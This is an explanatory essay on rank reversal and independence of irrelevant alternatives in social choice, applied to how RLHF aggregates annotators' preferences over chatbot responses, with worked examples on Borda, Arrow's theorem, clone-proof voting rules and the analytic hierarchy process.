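# Irrelevant alternatives and rank reversal when aggregating preferences over AI behaviors

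## What does it mean for an irrelevant option to change the winner?

Rank reversal occurs when adding or removing a third option changes the order of two others. In an election, for example, a minor candidate can decide which of two major candidates wins. Rank reversal also arises in AI development, where companies train and rank chatbots by collecting many people's judgments about which answers are better and combining them into a single ordering. That ordering can depend on the set of options on offer, which choice theorists call the menu.

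Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways: A is direct, B is cautious, and C is a clumsier version of B. Of 100 annotators (people hired to judge answers), 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. If A and B are the only options, A wins by 60 to 40. Suppose we then add C and score each answer by its average win rate against the other two.

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
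|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

B now wins, though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. B moves ahead because every annotator prefers it to C, while A beats C by only 60 to 40. The annotators who like caution prefer a clumsy cautious answer to a direct one. C comes last, and nobody would consider using it.

This average win rate is the Borda score. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, sets out the more familiar version, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Here A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. Dividing these by 200, the number of comparisons each answer takes part in, gives the win rates in the table.

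Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, looked at majorities instead. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here it is A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the Borda winner loses a majority vote to A. A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every option loses to another, which is called a majority cycle.

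The example gives some reason to think that B's win under the Borda score is a mistake. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) reaches that verdict about a similar case with five candidates. A defender of the Borda score would argue that the 40 annotators who prefer B seem to feel more strongly, because they placed a whole answer between B and A, while the other 60 placed nothing between A and B. But the 40 had an answer to place there only because somebody happened to write a bad version of B. If the third answer had been a bad version of A, ranked just below A by everyone, A would have won by 0.8 to 0.4. Because the result depends so much on which bad draft was included, the Borda score is a poor measure of how strongly the annotators feel.

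A clone is an option that everyone regards as equivalent to another, and an approximate clone is nearly equivalent, such as a paraphrase. C is not an exact clone of B, because every annotator prefers B. The two do pass a looser test that voting theorists often use, under which candidates are clones if every voter ranks them side by side. In this example, B benefits from C because C is slightly worse. If C were an exact clone, and a tie counted as half a win, B would score only 0.45 and A would stay in front with 0.6.

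### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that has learned to imitate a very large body of text. They show annotators a prompt with two candidate responses and ask which is better. If annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs. Next they fit a reward model, a network that assigns a single score to any response to any prompt, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

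To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option one score and derives the chance that one beats another from the difference:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A beats B 60 times in 100, the formula puts A's score about 0.41 above B's.

When annotators disagree, as the 60 and the 40 in the example do, fitting one score per answer settles the dispute between them, much as an election would. Under idealized conditions, the resulting scores order responses exactly as Borda scores do. The usual reading is that the scores estimate a true quality, which annotators perceive with noise, and that more data will make the estimates more accurate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reading fails when annotators really do disagree, because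 they are not making errors about a shared standard.

Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score in a way that suits this setting. Annotators never see every possible response, only pairs drawn from some distribution, the comparison pool. The Borda score of a response y is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a random draw from the pool:

Borda(y) = average, over responses y′ drawn from the pool, of P(y beats y′)

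So the winner can depend on how common each response is in the pool, as well as on which responses are in it. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, however A and B divide the rest. C's share depends on how often the system that writes the candidate answers produces clumsy, cautious ones, not on the annotators.

A small reversal at this stage can also have a large effect. Halpern and colleagues note that when developers push the language model hard toward high scores, even a small gap between two responses' scores can move a large share of the model's output from one response to the other.

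### Three conditions with one name

Writers on voting, individual choice and RLHF often mean different things by "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Three conditions need to be distinguished, two of which concern groups. In those two, S is the menu and R is the annotators' complete rankings of all the options, including those not on the menu. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives the definitions that separate the two most clearly.

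**Arrow's independence condition**, introduced by the economist Kenneth Arrow, requires that the group's ranking of a menu S not depend on anyone's preferences over options outside S. Formally, if two sets of rankings R and R′ agree on every comparison within S, then the group ranks S the same way under both. The menu stays fixed while preferences involving other options vary.

Suppose the developer rules out C, leaving only A and B on the menu, but keeps the scores from the three-way comparison. B leads A by 0.7 to 0.6. If the 40 cautious annotators then move C to the bottom of their lists, ranking B, A, C, A's score rises to 0.8 and A takes the lead. This is a violation because all 100 annotators still compare A and B exactly as they did before.

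**Menu independence** requires that, if preferences stay fixed, removing options leaves the order of the remaining ones unchanged. Formally, if S′ is a subset of S, the group's rankings of S and of S′ agree on every pair in S′. The opening example violates this condition because A moves from second place to first when C is removed and the scores are recalculated.

A developer who uses Borda scores must violate one of these two conditions but can choose which. Holliday and Pacuit distinguish a global Borda count, which scores options against everything on the original ballot, from a local one, which first deletes any options that are no longer available. Under the global count, B stays ahead of A when C is withdrawn, as menu independence requires, but that order still depends on opinions about C. The local count removes those opinions along with C, as Arrow's condition requires, but this moves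 A ahead of B.

Arrow contributed to the confusion. To motivate his condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the polling, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) points out that it is natural to suppose everyone's preferences stay the same and only the set of available candidates shrinks. That sounds more like menu independence. Some scholars conclude that Arrow mixed up two conditions, and others dispute this. Peitler and Schlag argue that Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it as a condition, by having society choose from every menu according to one ranking of all the options.

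Most textbooks combine the two by requiring that the group's order of x and y depend only on how individuals rank x against y. Arrow's theorem, in its standard statement, is that no rule for three or more options can satisfy this pairwise version together with a few other modest-looking requirements. Peitler and Schlag note that the pairwise version follows from Arrow's own wording only if menu independence also holds.

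Menu independence also has a counterpart for a single person, which the economist Amartya Sen labeled condition α. If someone picks x from a large menu, and x is still there when the menu shrinks, x should still be among their picks. In the standard violation, which Holliday and Pacuit credit to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner chooses apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry after hearing that there is also cherry. The diner seems confused, but a violation can also seem polite. In Sen's own example, which Peitler and Schlag retell, a guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but leaves the apple when it is the last one.

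**Luce's independence condition**, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, concerns probabilities of choice. The ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options must be the same in every menu that contains both:

P(x chosen from S) / P(y chosen from S) = P(x chosen from T) / P(y chosen from T)

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with chatbot messages that violates Luce's condition. A chatbot guesses a user's favorite pet, and half of users love dogs and half love cats. When the options are "dog" and "cat", users split evenly. When "feline" is added, the cat lovers divide between two words for the same animal, so the shares become one half for "dog" and a quarter each for "cat" and "feline". The ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2. A model that obeys Luce's condition must keep that ratio at 1. With all three messages equally good, it predicts a third for each,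 so it wrongly predicts that adding a synonym for "cat" reduces the share for "dog".

The same arithmetic produces the classic spoiler. Suppose 60 percent of users are cat lovers and the most popular message wins. "Cat" beats "dog" by 60 to 40, but if half the cat lovers switch to "feline", "dog" wins with 40 percent against 30 for each cat message. Holliday and Pacuit describe the 2000 presidential election in Florida in these terms. George W. Bush came first with both Al Gore and Ralph Nader on the ballot, though a majority of voters probably preferred Gore to Bush. A near-copy hurts the original when only first choices count, whereas a worse copy helped the original in the opening example.

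Luce called his condition a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, but a later reviewer of the various independence conditions put it in "a different category altogether". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) proves that choices satisfy Luce's condition exactly when the options that a person ever picks from a menu are the best ones there according to some fixed ranking, and the person breaks ties among them with odds that do not change from menu to menu. The fixed ranking is a form of menu independence for one chooser. The result does not concern combining different people's preferences, so it relates Luce's condition closely to condition α and more distantly to the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

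In the A, B, C example the conditions visibly come apart. Suppose each annotator simply picks a favorite. From A and B the picks are 60 and 40, and with C added they are still 60 and 40, so the ratio that Luce's condition protects has not moved for this pair, even as the Borda order of A and B flips. (It does move for A and C, from 60 to 40 on their own to 60 to 0 with B present.)

This also explains why it can be right to say both that RLHF assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives and that it violates it. Xu and colleagues, who say RLHF assumes independence, mean that the usual formulas for predicting annotators' choices, such as Bradley-Terry, assume Luce's condition. Those who say RLHF violates independence usually mean that its ranking resembles a Borda ranking, and so can change when options are added or removed.

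### What counts as an option

In an election the options are the names on the ballot, but in AI training the developer or theorist has to decide what counts as an option. That decision affects how easily reversals occur.

The most common choice is to treat each individual response as an option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) takes the options for a given prompt to be all possible responses up to some maximum length. There are far too many of these for anyone to inspect, so training relies on samples, which contain many approximate clones. Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens because a language model concentrates its output around a few substantive answers and phrases each of them in many ways. Developers can find and merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to remove. The number of paraphrases of each answer depends as much on sampling and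 filtering as on anyone's preferences.

One can instead treat a type of behavior as the option. Xu and colleagues analyze a simple case in which every message belongs to one of two categories, such as conservative or liberal commentary, and people care only about the category. In the running example, B and C would both count as "cautious", and "direct" would win by 60 to 40 however many cautious drafts there were. This removes the reversal, but someone has to decide that B and C are the same type, and the 100 annotators, who all prefer B to C, might not agree that the difference is negligible.

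The option can also be a whole model. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) credits Conitzer and colleagues with observing that the alternatives in a vote could be all the possible settings of a network's parameters, or all of its possible answers. Public leaderboards compare whole models, so the alternatives are the entrants, and a slightly weaker release of an existing model can serve as C.

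*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that ethical principles could replace people as the voters, with each principle ranking the responses by its own standard. The arithmetic of the example would be the same if principles that favor directness had 60 percent of the weight and principles that favor caution had 40 percent.

A chatbot does not have to choose one winner. *Jackpot!* describes a language model as a probability distribution over responses, so its output for each prompt is a kind of lottery. A model could give answer A to 60 percent of users and B to 40 percent, and adding C to the training data might shift those odds without an outright change of winner.

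## Can any fair way of combining preferences be immune to irrelevant options?

If people submit only rankings, the answer is no. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options and any finite number of people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a genuine ranking. This covers every pair of options (ties are allowed) and is transitive: if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
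- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever everyone else thinks.

Majority voting on each pair meets the fourth condition, the pairwise form of independence, because the order of A and B depends only on how many people prefer each to the other. But it fails the second condition, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three annotators rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

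No other rule does better if it treats all annotators alike and all options alike. Under such a rule, a two-to-one split must have the same result for every pair. If the majority always wins, the three annotators above produce a circle, and if the minority always wins, they produce the same circle backwards. That leaves calling every two-to-one split a tie, which fails when three annotators rank the options ABC, ACB and BAC. They split two to one on A against B and on B against C, so both pairs tie. Transitivity then forces a tie between A and C, although all three annotators prefer A to C. Arrow's theorem is more general, because it replaces equal treatment with the much weaker demand that nobody be a dictator.

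The circle also rules out menu independence for any rule that follows the majority when only two options are left. If the rule picks A from the three, withdrawing B makes C the winner by two to one. The same problem arises if the rule picks B or C, since each also loses to one of the others. A three-way tie doesn't help either, because withdrawing any option breaks it.

One way around the problem is to hope that such combinations of rankings never come up. Stanford's textbook chapter discusses "single-peaked" preferences, where the options lie along a line, say from most cautious to most direct, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Majority preferences then never form a cycle, at least when the number of voters is odd. But annotators judge responses on accuracy, tone and length, so a single line will often fit their preferences poorly.

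Otherwise, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a rule that works from rankings has to let opinions about other options affect the order of A and B. One can still try to limit which other options matter.

### Protection against copies

In 1934 Joe Dunne narrowly beat Peter Zimmerman in Oregon's Republican primary for governor, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, while the two Republicans together received 182,442. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses this election to introduce a condition that the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987.

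Tideman used the looser test for clones, which requires only that every voter rank them side by side. The cautious answer B and its clumsy version C pass this test. **Independence of clones** requires that adding or removing a clone not change whether a member of its group wins, or whether any particular option outside the group wins.

Another condition, **independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives**, requires that an option have no effect on which option wins if there is another option that everyone prefers to it. The dominated option need not be a clone of the one that dominates it, since some voters may rank other options between the two.

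Several well-known rules behave differently on these two conditions. Plurality elects the option with the most first places. Copeland's rule elects the option that beats the most others by a majority. Ranked pairs, Tideman's own proposal, goes through the majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a circle with those already accepted. The Schulze method uses chains of options in which each beats the next, and measures a chain's strength by its smallest margin. An option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

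| Rule | Independent of clones? | Independent of options that everyone ranks below another? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes |
| Borda | No | No |
| Copeland | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking | No |
| Schulze | Yes | No |

The clone column follows the comparison of sixteen rules in Schulze (2018), *The Schulze Method of Voting*. Ranked pairs needs the proviso because the original version failed the test. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) reports that Zavist and Tideman had to refine it. Plurality passes in the last column because an option that everyone ranks below another never gets a first place, so it takes no votes from other options.

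Borda is especially vulnerable to added copies. In the opening example, one slightly worse copy was enough to overturn a 60 to 40 lead. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that enough such copies of b can overturn any lead a has over b, provided at least one voter prefers b to a. If a share p of voters prefer a, the number of copies must exceed (2p − 1)/(1 − p). When p is 99 percent, it takes 99 copies, which is unrealistic in an election, but a language model could easily generate that many.

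Borda does satisfy a weaker form of independence, which Stanford's chapter sets out. If every voter keeps the same order of x and y and the same number of options between them, the winner cannot change from x to y. This condition again assumes that a wider gap in a ranking shows a stronger preference, and copies of an option undermine that assumption just as the clumsy draft did.

Copeland's rule fails on the three-annotator circle. A, B and C each beat one other option, so they tie. Suppose we add a worse copy of A that every annotator ranks just below A. Then A beats B and the copy, C beats A and the copy, and B still beats only C, so B drops out of the tie.

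The way ranked pairs can go wrong is less obvious. Suppose 13 annotators rank three answers, X, Y and Z, plus a fourth, X′, which they all rank below X.

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, X′, Y, Z |
| 2 | X, Z, X′, Y |
| 4 | Y, Z, X, X′ |
| 3 | Z, X, X′, Y |

Without X′, X beats Y by 9 to 4, Y beats Z by 8 to 5, and Z beats X by 7 to 6. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and rejects the third, which would complete a cycle, so X wins. Adding X′, a worse version of X, makes Z win instead. Z beats X′ and X′ beats Y, both by 9 to 4, so ranked pairs accepts these results before it reaches Y's win over Z. It then rejects Y's win, which would complete a cycle through X′, so nothing blocks Z's narrow win over X.

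*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) shows that the Schulze method can fail in a similar way, and proposes a rule that doesn't. River works like ranked pairs but also ignores any further result against an option that has already lost one. X′ loses to X by 13 to 0, so River never counts Z's win over X′, and X wins with or without X′. With suitable tie-breaking, River meets both conditions in the table. It still isn't menu-independent. River picks X from X, Y and Z, but without Y, Z beats X by 7 to 6.

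Under Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and River, irrelevant options can change the winner only when majority preferences form a circle or tie. When there is a Condorcet winner, these rules elect it. In the example with the direct answer A, all four choose A with or without the clumsy draft. If circles are rare among annotators, giving up full independence does little harm in practice.

When majority preferences form a circle, the rules that resist clones often pick different winners, so immunity to clones leaves a lot undecided. Schulze simulated a million contests with ten options, each with a majority circle running through all ten, and found that ranked pairs and the Schulze method picked the same winner 58 percent of the time.

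Independence of clones also leaves open which clone should win. In an example from Berker and colleagues with 12 voters and two clones, instant runoff (eliminate the option with the fewest first places, transfer its votes, repeat) elects one clone although 9 of the 12 voters prefer the other. Instant runoff is independent of clones, so the condition permits this result. For a chatbot, it could mean giving the right answer in a wording that most people like less. Berker and colleagues study a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to pick the best group of clones and then the best clone within it. Most of the usual clone-proof rules fail it, though one variant of ranked pairs passes.

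### Asking how strongly people feel

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Suppose each annotator instead rates every answer from 0 to 10, and the group orders the answers by their total ratings. If annotators fix each rating before they see the menu, A's total doesn't depend on whether C is on the menu or on what anyone thinks of C. Both Arrow's independence condition and menu independence then hold.

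This requires a 9 from one annotator to mean as much as a 9 from another. People's choices can't establish that, because doubling all of someone's ratings doesn't change the preferences they describe, even preferences between gambles, such as a sure B against an even chance of A or C. Choices between gambles do show how large one gap is compared with another for the same person, but Peitler and Schlag prove that this is not enough. Even when a rule can use everyone's preferences over gambles, it can't satisfy both Arrow's independence condition and menu independence while treating people equally, respecting unanimous preferences and ranking gambles consistently.

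An obvious way to put people on the same footing is to stretch or shrink each person's ratings so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. But if "worst" and "best" mean worst and best on the menu, rank reversal comes back. Take the 60 annotators who rank A, B, C and the 40 who rank B, C, A, and give them some ratings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by each of the 60 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
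| Rating by each of the 40 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Total of fixed ratings | 620 | 760 | 440 |
| Rescaled total, only A and B on the menu | 60 | 40 | – |
| Rescaled total, all three on the menu | 60 | 88 | 24 |

With fixed ratings, B beats A whether or not C is present. With rescaling, A wins when only A and B are on the menu, because every annotator gives a full point to one and nothing to the other. When C arrives, it becomes the worst option for the 60. Their rating for B rises from 0 to 0.8, and B takes the lead. (The same arithmetic causes trouble when the things being combined are criteria instead of people.)

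Annotators may also deliberately rescale their own ratings. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 while two others give it a 6. By reporting 0 instead, the first evaluator pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to what they wanted. Someone who cares about A against B has a similar reason to give one of them a 10 and the other a 0, however small the real difference. Once people do that, their ratings depend on which options are offered, even if the formula doesn't. Taking the median instead of the average would remove the incentive in the paper's example, since the median is 6 either way.

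### Letting the context count

Peitler and Schlag don't think rank reversal should always be prevented. They believe both independence conditions discard useful information, and they propose relaxing one of them slightly.

They argue against Arrow's condition with an example from the economist David Pearce. Someone has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness, while under y the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, but y is plainly better, and the children's rankings of x and y don't show why.

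For each of the first four children, Peitler and Schlag add a conceivable but unavailable option in which that child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Compared with dying, one toy more or less hardly matters. If each child's scale runs from 0 for dying to 1 for the best outcome, the children's scores add up to 4 for x and almost 5 for y. Arrow's condition rules out this comparison because it relies on preferences about unavailable options.

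Against menu independence they use Sen's polite guest, for whom taking an apple is a different act when it is the last one.

Each of their two theorems keeps one of the conditions and weakens the other. Both theorems require the group's evaluation to treat people equally, to respect unanimous preferences and to obey the standard axioms for choosing between gambles. Both lead to a formula of the same shape:

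score(x) = sum over people of (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Here u is a person's utility, a number that represents their preferences over gambles. Anyone indifferent between all the options contributes 0.

- The first theorem keeps Arrow's condition in full. Menu independence has to hold only when the removed options are "comparable" to those that remain, which means that each person finds them no better than the best remaining option and no worse than the worst. The only rule that qualifies is the formula with *worst* and *best* taken over the menu.
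- The second theorem keeps menu independence in full. Preferences about off-menu options may now affect the result, but not when those options are comparable to the rest. The only rule that qualifies is the formula with *worst* and *best* taken over all possible options, on the menu or not.

Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. For 100 annotators that is 204, far fewer than the number of possible replies to a prompt.

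The first rule produces the rescaled totals in the table above. Under that rule, C can reverse the order of A and B because the 60 annotators rate it below both. A third answer that every annotator rated between A and B would not have changed their order. Under the second rule, if A, B and C were the only possible answers, B would stay ahead of A by 88 to 60 even after the developer withdrew C.

Pearce's example counts against the first rule. With only x and y on the menu, that rule gives x four points and y one, so x wins and the fifth child dies. Peitler and Schlag respond by recommending the first rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what is achievable, and the second for public policy, where it keeps a series of yes-or-no decisions consistent.

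One can also accept Pearce's verdict without accepting that unavailable options should count. Most people would choose y because they already know, without listing four other ways a child could die, that a death matters more than a toy. On this reading, the example shows that a rule needs some way to compare what is at stake for different people. Fixed ratings on a common scale would provide one, if anybody could make them trustworthy. The imaginary deaths are a good substitute here because Peitler and Schlag chose them to bring out the stakes, whereas a batch of sampled chatbot answers is not chosen for that purpose.

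### What independence protects

The strongest practical argument for independence is that without it, people can change the result by choosing what to nominate. Berker and colleagues mention that Tideman recalled winning a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Near-duplicates are much easier to obtain when the options are written drafts or AI models. Worse copies are just as easy to make, since, as Döring and colleagues point out, one can take any existing option and make it worse in every respect.

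Rescaling over the menu can be manipulated in the same way. In the ratings example, when A and B are the only options, the gap between them is worth a full point to each of the 60. Adding C shrinks it to 0.2. So B's supporters can weaken the other side by nominating an option that side hates, even if it has no chance of winning.

*Cloning in Elections* (2014) finds that the cheapest set of clones that would successfully manipulate an election appears harder to compute under Borda than under some other rules. This difficulty offers little protection when clones take almost no effort to make and adding many of them works without careful selection.

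Rescaling over all possible options avoids the nomination problem only if someone fixes the list of possibilities in advance and nobody can tamper with it. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, so they recommend sticking to their two rules.

The second rule also requires each person's opinion of options that nobody can have. For a chatbot, that means each annotator's view of the best and worst conceivable replies to a prompt. Annotators normally see only a few replies, so developers would have to guess, and their guesses would greatly affect the result. If an annotator regards some conceivable reply as a catastrophe, the formula compresses all their preferences among ordinary replies into a narrow band near the top of the scale, and they lose most of their influence over those replies. A rule that satisfies Arrow's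 condition doesn't require these opinions, and Peitler and Schlag themselves suggest the menu-based rule when information about off-menu preferences is missing.

No reasonable rule can remove every incentive to manipulate which options are available. Berker and colleagues cite a theorem by Dutta and colleagues about candidates who have their own preferences over who wins. Under any rule that elects a unanimous favorite and has no dictator, a candidate can sometimes get a result they prefer by dropping out. Independence of clones removes this incentive in one important case, when candidates care above all about their own group of clones winning, as members of a party might. Under a clone-independent rule, none of these candidates does better by staying out of the race.

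## Why does adding an option reverse rankings that combine several criteria?

Rank reversal can also happen when one person decides alone. Someone who judges options on several criteria has to put the scores on a common scale before adding them up, and that scale often depends on which options are being compared.

Researchers have studied rank reversal most closely in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a decision method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviewed 130 articles on rank reversal, 99 of which dealt with AHP.

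In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty describes the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). The user compares the criteria in pairs to set their weights. Then, for one criterion at a time, they compare the options in pairs on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely dominant). To be consistent, a user who calls A twice as good as B and B three times as good as C must call A six times as good as C. Consistent judgments give one number per option, and only the ratios between these numbers are meaningful. AHP divides each number by the sum for all options on that criterion, multiplies the result by the criterion's weight, and adds across criteria.

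Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding a copy of the best option can make that option lose first place. Their example, which Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduce, has three criteria of equal weight.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score without the copy | Score with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
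| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |
| Sum without the copy | 11 | 11 | 18 | | |
| Sum with the copy | 20 | 12 | 27 | | |

The column sums explain the reversal. B is 8 points better than A on criterion 1, 8 points worse on criterion 2 and 1 point better on criterion 3. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the column sums, B's lead over A is

(8/S₁ − 8/S₂ + 1/S₃) / 3

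With three options, S₁ and S₂ are both 11, so B's 8-point lead on criterion 1 cancels its 8-point deficit on criterion 2, and B wins on criterion 3. The copy of B adds 9 to S₁ but only 1 to S₂. As a result, a point on criterion 1, B's main strength, counts for little more than half of what it did, while a point on criterion 2 keeps over 90 percent of its value.

The new option doesn't have to be an exact copy. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, gives an example with two equally weighted criteria, where A scores 1 and 3 and B scores 3 and 1, so they tie. Adding C, which scores 2 and 1, puts A ahead by 23/60 to 21/60. C is worse than B on the first criterion and equal to it on the second. In AHP, a worse version of B hurts B because it takes up part of the total on the criterion where B is strong. It had the opposite effect in the opening example of clumsy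 and direct answers, because the Borda score rewards an option for each rival it beats.

The decision theorist James Dyer made a similar point by replacing the copy in Belton and Gear's example with a slightly worse option, (8, 1, 8). A still overtakes B, by 0.37 to 0.30. Peng and colleagues object that the nine-point scale has no value for a ratio of 9 to 8. If the user rounds it to 1, A and B start out tied, and a copy of B then puts A ahead by 0.37 to 0.28. They don't count breaking a tie as a reversal, but adding the copy still determines which option ranks first. Saaty also allows decimals when options are close, so the original numbers are legitimate.

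In *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) objects more broadly that people's judgments are too imprecise for such examples to prove anything. Imprecision is a good reason not to take B's original lead of 0.02 seriously, but it doesn't explain why adding a copy of B should turn that near-tie into a clear win for A.

### Dividing by the best score instead

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each column by its largest number instead of its sum. In their example, the largest number is 9 on every criterion, with or without the copy, so B stays ahead by 0.70 to 0.67. Adding a copy never changes a column's maximum, so it can't reverse the ranking under this method.

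It doesn't protect against every new option. Saaty and Vargas (1984) responded with a counterexample in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, and another is easy to construct from the same numbers. Adding an option E with (18, 1, 1) doubles the maximum on criterion 1, which halves the value of B's 9 there.

| | Column maxima 9, 9, 9 | Column maxima 18, 9, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.54 |
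| C | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| E | – | 0.41 |

A now beats B, and E finishes behind both. (A ratio of 18 to 1 is off Saaty's scale, but the user only has to call E twice as good as B.)

Belton and Gear replied in 1985 that Saaty and Vargas had misapplied their method, because a criterion's weight has to change when its maximum does. If E doubles the maximum on criterion 1, criterion 1 should count twice as much relative to the others, which restores the order of A and B. Saaty's own remedy is equivalent. It keeps dividing by the original maximum and lets new options score above 1.

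With either correction, E ranks first, ahead of B and A, instead of third. So the uncorrected method misplaced E as well as reversing A and B. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, work through a similar case using column sums. Adding a third option reverses the order of the other two, and the new option ranks between them. After either of two corrections, the new option ranks first and the other two keep their original order. They explain that dividing by a new total changes the unit of measurement, so weights that were right for the old unit are wrong for the new one.

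Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, likewise argues that AHP's rankings are arbitrary when users set the criteria's weights without reference to the options. He proposes multiattribute utility theory, which ties each criterion's weight to a fixed range of values. An analyst then asks whether a particular saving matters more than a particular number of extra square feet, rather than whether price matters more than size.

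Schoner's example with houses shows why the vaguer question has no answer. Suppose we could measure the value of every feature in the same units:

| | Location | Size | Condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| House B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| House C | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

For house A, location is worth four times as much as size, while for house B, size is worth two and a half times as much as location. Schoner and his colleagues would have the user set the weights by comparing the total value of location across the houses on the menu with the total value of size, and again whenever the menu changes. The weights are in the ratio 24:15:6 with only A and B, and 44:17:14 with C. The scores match the true totals in both cases. If the user keeps the old weights after C is added, A scores higher than C, though they are worth the same.

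These corrections need a reference point, and the choice of reference point can decide the winner. Peng and colleagues apply Belton and Gear's revised method to the same three options twice, adding them in different orders. B finishes ahead of A by 67 to 63 when A is added first, but A finishes ahead by 28 to 18 when B is added first. They conclude that the method still suffers from rank reversal, but this overstates the result, because no ranking reverses within either sequence as options are added. The difference comes from the starting assumption that the criteria have equal weight. In one sequence, this means that A's performance is worth the same on every criterion, while in the other it means that B's is. Only the user can say which of these claims about their values is true.

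Multiplying scores instead of adding them avoids the problem. Dividing a column by any constant then changes every option's product by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. With Belton and Gear's numbers, the products are 72 for A, 81 for B, 1 for C and 18 for E, whichever other options are included. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object that multiplying gives wrong answers when the true values are known and additive. For example, the products for the houses are 500 for A and 320 for C, though both are worth 30. One very low number also greatly reduces an option's product, which may or may not be what the user wants.

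### Can scarcity justify the reversal?

Saaty and his colleagues accepted the arithmetic but denied that rank reversal was always a fault. They retell a story about a woman shopping for a hat in a small town. She likes two hats about equally but leans toward one. Then the clerk finds a second copy of her favorite, and she buys the other hat to avoid the risk of meeting someone in the same one. Adding a copy reversed her choice, and the reversal was not irrational.

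Saaty gives a numerical example of this in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, weighting style at 0.4 and rareness at 0.6. With two hats, the favorite is three times as stylish as the other and equally rare, so it scores 0.6 to the other's 0.4. Adding a copy of the favorite makes the other hat six times as rare as either of the identical ones, so it now scores about 0.51 to their 0.25 each.

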